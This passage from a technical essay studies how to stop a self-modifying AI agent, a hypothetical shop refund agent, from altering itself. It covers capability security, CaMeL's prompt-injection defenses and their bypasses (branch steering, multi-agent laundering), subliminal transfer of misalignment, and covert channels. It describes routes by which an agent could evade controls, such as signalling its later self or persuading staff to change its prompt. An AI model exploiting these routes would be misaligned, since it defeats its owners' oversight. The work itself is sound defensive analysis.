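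A rank-1 adapter is small compared with a model but large compared with the refund record. Even on a single matrix of this model, it contains thousands of numbers, or roughly 100,000 bits or more. Low rank limits the direction of a change but not the amount of information in it. None of these experiments produced misalignment with 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues also found that training on example answers, which these experiments used, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did for the same performance. It is therefore still unknown whether a few hundred bits are enough to make a model broadly harmful.

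### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues reproduced it and looked for its limits in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. A program threw out every answer that contained anything but three-digit numbers and separators. They then trained another copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it about its favourite animal.

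With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and wolves, the share of the student's answers that contained the word rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a rank-32 adapter. The preference passed through the program that filtered the lists, which is a strict type check. But the channel was not narrow, since 10,000 lists have room for about 300,000 bits even at three numbers per list. The experiment is evidence that checking the form of data doesn't control its effect on a model trained on it, but it isn't evidence about very short messages.

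Nief and colleagues also found that the effect was fragile. It was weaker at lower and higher ranks, with 22.0% at rank 256, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It nearly vanished when the test prompt differed from the training prompt, falling from 50.4% to 12.9% with a blank prompt. Preferences for some animals never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect at all. Switching the adapter off only at the word "Qwen" in the model's standard prompt removed most of the preference. Cloud and colleagues had found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply there.

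*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studied the transfer of misalignment instead of animal preferences. In one set-up, the student wrote all the text itself on harmless prompts, and the misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each piece of text, so a filter on the teacher's text would have had nothing to inspect. The student still became misaligned, and more strongly than when it trained on the teacher's own writing. These experiments too used LoRA adapters, so they don't settle whether the effect survives full training. The misalignment was easy to reverse with an aligned teacher or with aligned examples on almost any subject.

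### Selecting behaviour and adding knowledge

A defender of narrow channels can accept these results and still argue that a small edit mostly selects among things the model can already do. On this view, a few bits might bring out an unwanted behavior, but they can't supply a large body of new knowledge.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four pairs of models, each an original and a version that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics. As the original wrote its answers, they checked which token (a word or piece of a word) the improved version would have chosen at each point. The two disagreed at only 1% to 4% of points, and the improved version's choice was almost always among the original's top five. When they substituted the improved version's choices at just those points, the original became exactly as accurate as the improved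 version. Random replacements did not help. At least in these models, the gain in accuracy came from changing a few choices, almost always to tokens the original already ranked highly.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured this by counting the bits in the shortest programs they could find for adapting a model. The count includes any examples or adapter inside the program, but not the model or standard software libraries. Before adaptation, their three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. These programs depend on what the model learned in its original training. The best score they could get from the 7-billion-weight version was 1.1% with random weights, compared with 67.6% with the weights from that training.

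Reaching top scores could take far more bits. The smallest model, SmolLM3, kept improving on GSM8K up to about 6 gigabytes. So a short message seems unable to produce some of what a model can be made to do.

This is less reassuring about the refund agent than it sounds, because the agent can already pay refunds and needs no new knowledge to do harm. It can also look up missing information in a ticket or on a web page while it works, so the record only has to change what the agent does with that information.

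The measurements are also upper bounds. No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so a figure of 6 gigabytes means only that Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't find anything shorter. A safety argument needs a lower bound, a proof that no short message will produce the harmful behaviour, and their method can't supply one. Their results also suggest that the margin shrinks after the further training that prepares a model for users. Before that training, Olmo3-7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, but afterwards programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any extra improvement. This may be partly because the further training included GSM8K's own training problems.

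An agent that keeps all its old records could assemble 4,358 bits from 169 of them, which takes less than six months at one edit a day. Overwriting the old records prevents this, but doesn't stop a message that fits into one record.

The better protection is that designers decide what each field does, as they did with the four tones. TinyLoRA's numbers act on every layer of the model, so nobody can list in advance what each value will do. If the designers added a field that set a single TinyLoRA number, the agent could alter its own model. Counting bits would not reveal this change, because the field would take up 16 bits, fewer than the existing record.

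### What a limit on bits rules out

A channel that carries $n$ bits can distinguish at most $2^n$ messages. If everything else about the agent and its surroundings stays the same, the agent can therefore end up in at most $2^n$ conditions. This strictly limits what it can remember through the channel. The refund record can't hold an arbitrary ten-digit phone number, which takes 33.2 bits. Even with the best possible code, tomorrow's agent could recover a random number of that length only 0.63% of the time. The record also can't hold a list of customers or a long, detailed plan.

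The same limit makes it hard to memorise training data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA for this reason, because guarantees about performance on new problems become useful only when the update is extremely small. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the shop its figure of 4,330 test tickets, shows why. With $b$ bits of update and $m$ random training problems, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the true accuracy falls short of the training accuracy by no more than

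$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For 208 bits and the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, the formula gives a bound of 9.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a single 16-bit number, the bound is 3.1 points. For an ordinary adapter with three million numbers, it is far above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

A limit on information also restricts control. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove that a controller that observes a system can reduce the system's entropy by at most

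$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

where $X$ is now the system's state, $C$ is the controller's, and $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most that a controller could achieve without looking. Each bit of information about the system therefore buys at most one extra bit of order. Suppose a lamp is on or off at random and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone. A controller that can't see the lamp can't make its state any more predictable, but one bit of information is enough to make sure that it ends up off. If the controller has a button that turns the lamp off whatever its state, it needs no information at all.

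Entropy doesn't measure damage, but the distinction still applies to the refund agent. Turning off the second check is like pressing the off button, because it works the same way for every ticket and requires no knowledge of the customers. Picking one of 1,000 waiting refunds to send to the wrong account takes about ten bits of information. A small record can stop the agent from carrying those bits over from yesterday, but the agent can still get them today by reading the tickets.

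## Capability security and the limits of what an agent can reach

Limiting the refund agent's five-field record does not limit its notes file, browser, ticket system or payments. Capability security, which dates back to work by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn in 1966, limits what a program can do by limiting what it can refer to.

### References that a program cannot forge

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and gives the right to use it. Shapiro, Smith and Farber, who designed the EROS operating system around capabilities, describe one as an object, such as a block of memory, paired with the permissions on it, such as reading and writing. The operating system keeps this pair in protected storage, and the program can refer to it only by the number of an entry on the program's own list. A program can make up any number, but a number with no entry gives it no access.

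A program can obtain a reference in four ways. Whoever set up the system may have given it one at the start. If it creates a new object, it gets the only reference to that object. Its own creator may give it some of the creator's own references. Or another program may introduce it. If a program called Alice holds references to two others, Bob and Carol, Alice can send Bob a message that contains the reference to Carol, and Bob can then use Carol too. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of programs with no reference between them can never acquire one, because no program can introduce them.

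In a capability system, if the refund agent starts without a reference to its prompt file and never receives one, it can't write to the file, even if it knows the file's exact name and location.

Most computers instead attach an access list to each file, which states who may read or write it. Both arrangements can be shown in a table with a row for each program and a column for each file, where an access list is a column and a program's capabilities are a row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two are not equivalent, because the table leaves out how programs name things and how the entries change. In practice, access lists also contain user accounts rather than individual programs, so every program a person runs gets all of that person's rights.

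Miller and Shapiro show the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two names. To open whatever files those names turn out to mean, the program needs the right to open any file the user can. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command shell opens both files first and passes the program two open connections, which are all it needs. (On an ordinary Unix system it runs with the user's full rights anyway.)

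Separating names from rights also allows a failure called the confused deputy, after a story Norm Hardy published in 1988. In Miller and colleagues' version, a compiler has the right to write to a file called BILL, where it records what users owe. Users can choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them types "BILL". The compiler then overwrites the billing records. It was supposed to have the right to write to that file, but used it for the wrong purpose. This attack would fail if users had to pass a reference instead of a name, because the user has no reference to BILL.

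The refund agent is also a deputy, because it uses the shop's payment rights to carry out customers' requests. A ticket might name someone else's order, but the agent couldn't refund it if the ticket system attached a reference to the customer's own order and the payment program accepted only that reference. A customer could still persuade the agent to refund the right order for a bad reason. Miller and colleagues also warn that a deputy with separate keys remains at risk if it tries each key until one works. A model that chooses among its tools based on a ticket it has just read has a similar weakness.

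### Permission and authority

Permission is what a program may do directly, while authority is every effect it can cause, including through other programs. Suppose the refund agent has no reference to its prompt file but can send requests to the shop's deployment service, the program that installs new versions of the agent. The agent requests a different prompt, and the service writes it to the file. The agent has authority over its prompt without permission to write to it, so an administrator's list of programs with that permission would not include the agent.

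Arrangements like this are often deliberate. Shapiro (2006) explained on a mailing list that in EROS a text editor can start programs that hold rights the editor lacks. Capability systems also use indirect access to make rights revocable. Alice can give Bob a reference to a small program, instead of a reference to Carol, and the program forwards his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. Bob has permission to use the forwarder and, while it works, authority over Carol.

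An analyst can bound a program's authority by looking only at which programs hold references to which, and assuming that every program will behave as badly as it can. According to Miller and Shapiro, this gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". If the question is whether the refund agent can change its prompt, the answer is "maybe", because a path leads through the deployment service. The analyst can get a tighter bound by also reading the code of the programs on that path. If the service accepts only a valid five-field record, the agent can't change its prompt through it.

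A narrow self-modification channel is an arrangement of this second kind. The agent holds a reference to a small program, which passes only a few requests on to a more powerful program. The limit on what the agent can do is therefore only as reliable as the small program's code.

### Whether capability systems can confine programs

Because references spread by introduction, many security researchers came to believe that capability systems could not stop references from spreading. They often cited a 1984 paper by W. E. Boebert, which considers a system with two levels of secrecy, in which information may flow up but not down. Alice works at the low level and may write to a low-level block of memory. Bob works at the high level and may read that block but not write to it. In Boebert's attack, Alice stores her capability to write to the block in the block itself. Bob reads the capability and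 can then write secrets to the block, where Alice can see them. Paul Karger later wrote of capability systems' "fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem".

Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if a program can send a capability wherever it can send data. In most capability systems, reading a capability from memory is a different operation from reading a number, so the system can let Bob read numbers but not capabilities. They also point out that the KeyKOS operating system had already confined programs in practice, as Karger himself had noted.

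Their reply doesn't cover systems in which a capability is just a secret string of bits, like a password, unless the designers add protection. This matters for AI agents because their rights to use outside services are usually text, such as an access key. An agent that can read its key can copy it into its notes or a ticket, and anyone who reads it there can use it.

Miller and Shapiro answer Boebert with a program in which a customer, Cassie, creates two untrusted programs and a variable they share. One program gets a reference that can only write whole numbers to the variable, and the other gets a reference that can only read it. If we look only at the references, the first program might be able to pass a capability to the second. But Cassie's code accepts only whole numbers, so no capability gets through, and nothing flows back. The code amounts to a typed interface, and it works because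 Cassie controls every reference that the two programs have. Miller and Shapiro also quote Boebert, who later described his paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

The defenders of capabilities are right about Boebert's attack, but they address a narrower problem than the one Lampson set. Miller and Shapiro leave out covert channels, such as signals sent through the timing of events. Their method also works only for programs that start in an environment the customer controls. In their example, a customer receives a calculator program as code and starts it herself, so it has only the references she gives it. If its maker instead runs the calculator as a web service, she can't tell what else it is connected to. Many agents depend on a model that another company runs on its own servers, and their owners can't tell what else that model is connected to either.

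### The EROS constructor

A customer who starts a program from somebody else's code still has to know which capabilities come with it. *The EROS Constructor* (Shapiro, 2005) explains how the EROS operating system handles this. The developer requests an empty constructor, a piece of trusted system code that will create copies of one program. The developer loads it with the capabilities each copy will start with, then seals it so that nobody can add more. Before creating a copy, the customer uses the constructor to check whether the copy would have any capability to the outside world apart from those the customer provides. The constructor can return the result immediately, however many capabilities it holds. The customer can also use the system program that makes constructors to check whether this one is genuine.

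In a message two days later, Shapiro clarified that the test checks for any reference that would let the new program write to something, or would let it obtain such a reference later. The test rejects a program that holds one of these references even if the program never uses it, because there is no general way to check that it never will.

The test covers only how the program starts. Brunswick (2005), another participant on the list, quotes Shapiro as saying that the test establishes "an initial condition" and that programs can send each other capabilities afterwards. Shapiro also accepted that covert channels make it impossible to confine data completely. Capabilities don't leak this way, because a covert channel can carry a number but not a reference. A program that holds a reference can still use it on behalf of another program, but that access ends when somebody shuts the holder down.

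A check like this would be useful each time an agent changes, because its owners could compare the new version's references with the old ones before starting it. But the constructor's test leaves out whatever the customer supplies, on the assumption that the customer meant to supply it. The refund agent would therefore pass even if the shop itself gave it a reference to the deployment service.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

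In slides from a talk in Cambridge, Shapiro (2004) stated that the confinement mechanism of EROS was verified but that its implementation was not and never would be. For seL4, another small operating system kernel with capabilities, however, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved two properties that hold for the kernel's C code. Their proof, presented in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, was checked by computer.

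Both proofs start from a policy. The system's designers sort everything in the system into components and write down which rights each component may have over each other one. Let $P$ be this set of rights, and let $A(s)$ be the rights that actually exist when the system is in state $s$. Authority confinement means that every call to the kernel, which takes the system from $s$ to $s'$, satisfies

$$A(s) \subseteq P \;\Rightarrow\; A(s') \subseteq P$$

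so the policy is an upper bound on how authority can spread. Integrity is an upper bound on writes. If anything differs between $s$ and $s'$, then $P$ must allow the component that made the call to change it in that way.

Integrity also carries over from one step to many. If it holds from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and from $s_1$ to $s_2$, it holds from $s_0$ to $s_2$, as long as the same policy applies. A rule about which things may change therefore can't weaken over many steps, whereas Zhang and Li's cap on weight edits could.

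Designers can apply the theorem without understanding a component's code. In Sewell and colleagues' example, a device connects a terminal to one of two networks and must keep the networks apart. The component that carries the traffic is a complete copy of Linux, with millions of lines of code that nobody could verify, but the policy still limits what it can write to. Nobody can verify a language model line by line either, so this kind of guarantee is attractive for an agent.

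The theorem holds only if the policy does not give the component in question full control over any other. The policy must also give the component every right over itself, because Sewell and colleagues always let a component reconfigure itself freely. Components that can pass capabilities to each other must be treated as a single component. In the network device, the small program that sets up the connections has too much power to meet these conditions, so the device's designers must verify that program separately.

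The proof took about ten person-months and 10,500 lines, and revealed no behaviour in seL4 that broke integrity. It doesn't cover confidentiality, which Sewell and colleagues left for later work, or show that a real system starts in a state that matches its policy. It also extends only down to the C code, so a fault in the compiler or the processor could still undermine the result.

The rule that a component may reconfigure itself causes the most trouble when the agent is self-modifying. If the shop counts the running agent, its prompt and its control code as one component, the theorem allows the agent to rewrite all of them. The shop therefore has to make the prompt and the code separate components that the agent has no right to write to. Even then, the agent can send a message to the deployment service, and the service can write to the prompt. The policy allows both steps, so the agent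 can get a new prompt without any step violating integrity.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies some of these ideas to agents that use language models. Its name stands for Capabilities for Machine Learning, but its capabilities are labels on data, not references to objects. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. One model, the planner, reads only the user's trusted request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads untrusted material such as emails, but it has no tools and can only return values in a predefined format. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy to decide whether to allow the call.

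Suppose a staff member asks the refund agent to pay the amount owed on ticket 512. The planner writes a program that opens the ticket, has the second model extract the amount as a number, and pays it. If the ticket also contains a claim that management has suspended second checks, the claim never reaches the planner, and the second model can't act on it. Someone who writes a dishonest ticket can still change the number. A policy might therefore block any payment above a limit if the amount is labeled as coming from a ticket.

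This protection makes agents less useful, though estimates of how much differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss in systems where one agent hands out work to others. On 112 multi-step professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

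For security, they adapted AgentDojo to groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so these results show only what separating the planner from untrusted data achieves:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
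| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added defenses, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL protects it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks adapted to the model might still succeed.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all worked the same way. In one demonstration, an agent reads a database of job applicants, a coordinating agent summarises the result, and a third agent sends the summary to a colleague. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treat the text as untrusted and ignore the instruction. But the coordinator puts the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treats the whole request as trusted. The third agent therefore sends the email, even though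 each agent individually worked as designed.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if a system has at least two agents in a hierarchy, one of its tools returns untrusted data, and the agents can pass results along in the ordinary way, then some request will let that data change what the system does. In one case of the proof, an agent produces the tainted instruction and then receives it when called a second time. The refund agent is in the same position when its planner reads notes that it copied from a ticket.

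The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts. The planner reads a message that can't contain anything derived from a tool's output, and the rest is passed as labelled values that the planner can't read. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The same rule could apply to the refund agent's notes. Its planner would then no longer take instructions from a ticket, but it also couldn't learn a new procedure from one.

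More generally, designs like CaMeL have trouble whenever the steps of a task are themselves in untrusted data, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner has to prepare for whatever might appear. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

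An attacker could still influence which branch the agent took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan already contained a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Policies do little to prevent this, because a click at some point on a screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. If the refund agent's plan has one branch that runs the second check and one that skips it, an attacker may be able to write a ticket that makes the agent skip the check.

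*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL's labels can also miss information that comes from a branch the program doesn't take. For example, a program might set a variable to "skip the check" and change it only if a ticket looks suspicious. If the ticket looks innocent, the variable keeps its trusted label, even though its value depends on the ticket. Most systems that track information this way tolerate a leak of about one bit per run, which is enough to turn off the second check.

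Debenedetti and colleagues themselves named CaMeL's lack of formality as a limitation. Nikolaou and colleagues address it by checking the planner's program before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a diagram of its possible steps and tests the diagram against rules in temporal logic, which can express the order of events. The shop could require

$$\mathbf{A}[\,\neg\,\text{pay}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{check}\,]$$

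of every plan that pays a refund. This means that on every path the second check takes place, with no payment before it. If a plan fails, CaMeLoT shows the planner a path that breaks the rule and asks for a repair. Because it simplifies loops, it can reject some safe plans. A rule like this would block the branch that skips the check, but only if the shop keeps the rule itself out of the agent's reach.

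### When one grant leads back to the agent

Capability control lets the owners of a self-modifying agent list the agent's other routes to modifying itself, which a narrow form can't do. They can start from the references the agent holds and follow them outwards. The agent's prompt, code, memory and weights are each protected from deliberate use of those references if no chain of references leads there from the agent, or if every such chain passes through a program whose code limits what gets through. The owners can check this without predicting what the agent will try.

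This works well when each reference gives access to one thing, but many of an agent's tools give access to many. Shapiro describes a personal directory as a bundle of capabilities and an internet connection as a practically infinite one, and recommends putting a trusted program in front of each bundle to hand out single items. The refund agent's browser is such a bundle. The shop gave the agent web access so it could track parcels. But if the browser is logged in to the shop's internal network, and a page there controls the deployment service, the agent can use it to change its own prompt, even though nobody decided to allow that.

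Sometimes the owners intend an agent to have access that it could use to modify itself. A coding agent may need to submit changes to the repository that holds its own control code, and an agent that prepares training data may need access to the service that trains its model. Capability rules can't separate the useful requests from the harmful ones, because both use the same reference. The owners can put a checking program in between, but it has to evaluate code or training examples, which is much harder than checking a five-field record. They can also split the grant so that the agent can propose a change but only a person holds the reference that installs it.

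Splitting the grant doesn't stop the agent from persuading a person to change its prompt. The refund agent can file a ticket reporting a mistake in its prompt, and a member of staff who finds the report convincing will correct the prompt by hand. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent then has some authority over its prompt, though the last step depends on a person whose behaviour no one can determine by reading code.

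## Covert channels and how to look for them

Capability rules can stop the refund agent from writing to its prompt file. But an agent can also influence its later self through things nobody set up to carry messages, such as the time it takes to answer a ticket. Researchers have studied such signals since the 1970s, mainly to protect secrets, and much of their method also applies to an agent that changes itself.

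### Lampson's leaky service

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program, called the service, on private data. The service might do its job badly, but then the customer can complain about the wrong results. It might also pass the data to the service's owner, and the customer would probably never find out. Lampson wants a way to run any program so that it can't leak data. The program doesn't have to keep working, and it may get stuck if it tries to leak.

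Lampson lists seven ways for the data to get out. The service can keep the data until its owner next calls it. It can write to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner reads before the job ends. It can send a message to a program that the owner controls, or hide the data in its bill. The last two, which he credits to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, use file locks and the load on the machine.

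The service can signal through file locks even if it may only read files. Some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The owner's program can therefore tell whether the service has a certain file open, which conveys one bit. With two more files to signal "sent" and "received", the service can transmit a stream of bits. It can also signal through load by varying how much it computes and uses the disk, while another program measures how fast the machine responds. Other users add noise, but a suitable code can transmit the message as long as the service has any effect on the response speed.

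Lampson sorts these into storage channels (such as files and locks), legitimate channels (such as the bill), and covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information (such as system load). Later writers use "covert" more broadly. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the Orange Book, applies the word to any channel a program can exploit to transfer information against the security policy, whether through storage or timing. The broader sense suits an agent better because it depends on what the owners have allowed, not on what a file or clock is for.

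### The bill

The bill is the closest of Lampson's examples to a typed interface. The customer can't block it because the owner has to receive a copy, and a long itemised bill could hide a great deal of information. Lampson estimates that if the customer restricts the bill's form, it can still leak "a few bits or tens of bits".

A bill that is a single amount below $100, in dollars and cents, can take 10,000 values, so it can carry 13.3 bits. Rounding to whole dollars leaves 6.6 bits. An owner who keeps a year of daily rounded bills still collects about 2,400 bits.

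At 25.9 bits, the refund agent's record is about the size of the bill Lampson had in mind after the restrictions. He didn't consider the problem solved. To get to zero bits, he proposes masking, a rule under which the customer determines everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the service could only accept or refuse the job. In the shop, masking would mean that the harness alone calculates the record, for example by setting the number of retries from measured failure rates. This closes the channel, but it also stops the agent from using it to modify itself.

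### Rules for closing channels

Lampson's other rules would restrict a self-modifying agent just as severely. A confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next. Total isolation would also forbid it to call any other program, which Lampson rejects as impractical because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information and would have to be banned. His transitivity rule relaxes this by letting the program call others that are either trusted or confined themselves. The operating system can't be confined, so it must be trusted to block every channel it provides. Under the rule Lampson calls enforcement, it may have to slow the program down or add pointless disk operations to mask the load on the machine. A customer who finds this overhead too high can settle for a limit on the capacity of the covert channels.

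An agent that learns from one day to the next breaks the first rule by design, and one with tools can't be totally isolated. That leaves transitivity, which is hard to satisfy because the ticket system and every website where the agent can post must either be trustworthy or be unable to carry anything back to the agent.

All this depends on finding the channels. Lampson thinks their number is finite, but he doubts that any rigorous method will identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For the sake of argument, he treats his own examples as a complete list.

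Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that systems can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert channel seems to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in *Confinement*, a set of lecture slides by Hook, 2007). He found time hard to control because any program can estimate it by counting its own instructions and can also waste it.

He may have been too pessimistic about how much performance a system loses when its timing channels are slowed. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, describes fuzzy time, which randomises the clock that programs see. It slowed a VAX computer by only 5% to 6%, but it adds noise to the channel without closing it.

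Lipner's division is partly reassuring for the refund agent's owners. Today's agent and tomorrow's agent don't run at the same time, and the load that a program puts on a machine disappears when the program stops. A signal can therefore reach a later version only by leaving a stored trace, and Lipner thought stored traces were easy to control. But if the shop runs many copies of the agent at once, one copy can signal to another through load, and the second can write the message down. Timing information can also be stored directly, as when the ticket system records the minute of each reply.

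### Influence getting in

Lampson was worried about information getting out, but the danger in self-modification is influence getting in, with the present agent as the sender and its later self as the receiver. In computer security this is a question of integrity, which means that less trusted parts of a system can't influence more trusted parts except as allowed. Gligor points out that covert channels matter for any policy that limits the flow of information, whether it protects secrecy or integrity.

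His example is a program that prints company cheques. It runs at a high level of integrity because a trusted user starts it, but nobody has verified its code, which contains a hidden hostile part. The policy allows information to flow from the high level to the low level but not back. The hostile part sends a legal message to a program at the low level, which replies through a covert channel. An untrusted user at the low level can now influence whom the company pays. The hostile code can already print cheques, so it needs the covert channel only to receive instructions about which ones to print.

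Tomorrow's refund agent corresponds to the cheque program. Today's agent is less trusted because it reads tickets from strangers, so anything it passes to tomorrow's agent outside the five-field record flows in the forbidden direction. This doesn't require hidden hostile code in the shop's agent, because a language model may act on any text it reads.

Reversing the problem also changes what the victim can see. A leak leaves the customer with no evidence, but influence does harm only if it changes what the later agent does, and the shop can check refunds against orders. Self-modification is therefore closer to the other harm Lampson describes, a service that does its job badly. He saw no general technical solution to that problem short of certifying the program.

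Whether a path counts as covert depends on the policy. The agent's notes are an authorised channel if the shop allows them, however much they change its behaviour, but they violate a policy that only the record may carry anything from one day to the next. The shop has to write its policy down before it can search for violations, and it should begin with the obvious paths. Gligor argues that looking for covert channels is pointless where a program can pass on the same information by legal means. An agent that can leave itself a sentence in plain English doesn't need to send itself information through file locks.

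### Noninterference

In 1982 Goguen and Meseguer gave an exact meaning to the idea that one user has no influence on another. In Gligor's version, several users send inputs to a system and get outputs back. Let $h$ be a history of inputs that ends with one from user $Y$, and let $Y(h)$ be the output that $Y$ then receives. Let $h/X$ be the same history with every input from user $X$ deleted. Then $X$ is noninterfering with $Y$ if

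$$Y(h) = Y(h/X)$$

for every such history. $Y$ always sees exactly what it would have seen if $X$ had never done anything.

For the refund agent, let $X$ be everything that today's agent does apart from filling in the record, and let $Y$ be tomorrow's agent. Suppose today's agent writes a note, a customer opens a ticket, and tomorrow's agent starts work by loading its notes. If we delete the writing of the note, tomorrow's agent loads something different, so $X$ interferes with $Y$. The definition covers histories of any length, so a note that the agent first opens next month still counts.

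Nobody can check every history one by one, but the unwinding theorem, which Goguen and Meseguer proved in 1984, reduces the problem to single steps. Two states are equivalent for $Y$ if $Y$ can't tell them apart, either now or after any further inputs. $X$ is noninterfering with $Y$ if and only if each input from $X$ leaves the system in a state that is equivalent, for $Y$, to the state before. The shop can then check, for each action the agent could take, whether tomorrow's agent could ever notice it. Noninterference is stricter than the integrity that seL4 guarantees, which limits only writes.

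A language model's answers are partly random, so the two sides of the equation have to be probabilities of outputs, not single outputs. The shop can test the equation by starting one copy of tomorrow's agent from the real state and another from a state without today's traces, giving both the same tickets many times, and comparing what they do. A difference shows interference, but finding no difference on those tickets doesn't rule it out.

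The greater difficulty is that a useful agent fails the definition. If today's agent pays a refund, tomorrow's agent has to know, or it may pay the same refund again. The shop therefore needs an exception for the payment status of orders, and every exception is a channel. With 400 refunds a day, an agent that can pay each one today or leave it until tomorrow can pass on up to 400 bits, fifteen times as many as the record holds.

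### A matrix for the refund agent

Since the shop can't forbid all influence, it needs a list of the paths that influence could take. In 1983 Kemmerer proposed the shared resource matrix as a way to make one. The analyst lists every operation in the system and every resource the operations share, then marks which operations read or modify each resource. A possible channel exists wherever one party can modify a resource that another can read.

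The matrix below is a simplified version for the refund agent, with one row for each shared resource. It assumes that the shop keeps copies of parcel-tracking pages in a cache so they load faster the second time, and that it logs every tool call in a file the agent can't open.

| Shared thing | What today's agent can alter | What tomorrow's agent can read |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Any text | Any text |
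| Tickets | Replies, labels, open or closed | The whole ticket |
| Cache | Which pages have a stored copy | Whether a page loads quickly |
| Logs | One entry for each tool call | Nothing directly |
| Timing | How long each reply takes | Time stamps, length of the queue |

The next step is to add what the agent reads indirectly. Suppose a program goes through the logs each night and lists the most common errors on a help page that the agent consults. The errors today's agent makes can then influence what tomorrow's agent reads. Staff can also complete the path by reading the logs and adjusting the agent's instructions.

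In Gligor's description of the method, the analyst then labels each candidate L if the policy already allows a channel between the two parties, N if nobody can gain useful information from it, S if the sender and the receiver are the same process, and P if it is a potential covert channel. An analyst who regards the refund agent as one process could wrongly label every row S, when the concern is that the agent influences itself. The matrix is useful only if the analyst treats today's agent and tomorrow's agent as separate parties.

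The agent must also have a workable way to use a potential channel. If the shop empties the cache every night, no stored page reaches tomorrow's agent, and that row can be removed. Whether the timing row stays depends on how precisely the ticket system records time and how well the agent can control its speed. Notes and tickets don't need this check, because today's agent can write whole sentences in both.

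Gligor compares such a matrix, based on the reference manuals of a Unix system, with an automated analysis of the source code for three shared variables. The manuals missed about half of the operations that involved one variable and a third of those that involved another. Automatic tools that look only at the form of the code tend to report too many flows instead. In a system called SCOMP, they left 68 suspicious flows for people to examine, of which 14 were covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false alarms. The shop can read the source code of its harness, but probably not that of a ticket system it rents or of the websites the agent visits.

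Some channels are also hard to recognise as shared resources. Unix does not let a program delete a directory that still contains files. On a system with two levels of secrecy, a program at the high level can therefore send a signal by putting a file into a directory or taking it out. A program at the low level reads the signal by trying to delete the directory and checking for an error message. This channel carried about half a bit per second on an IBM PS/2. A ticket system that does not let anyone close a ticket with unfinished tasks would give the refund agent a similar signal, and few people would think to list an error message in the matrix.

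### The Orange Book's limits

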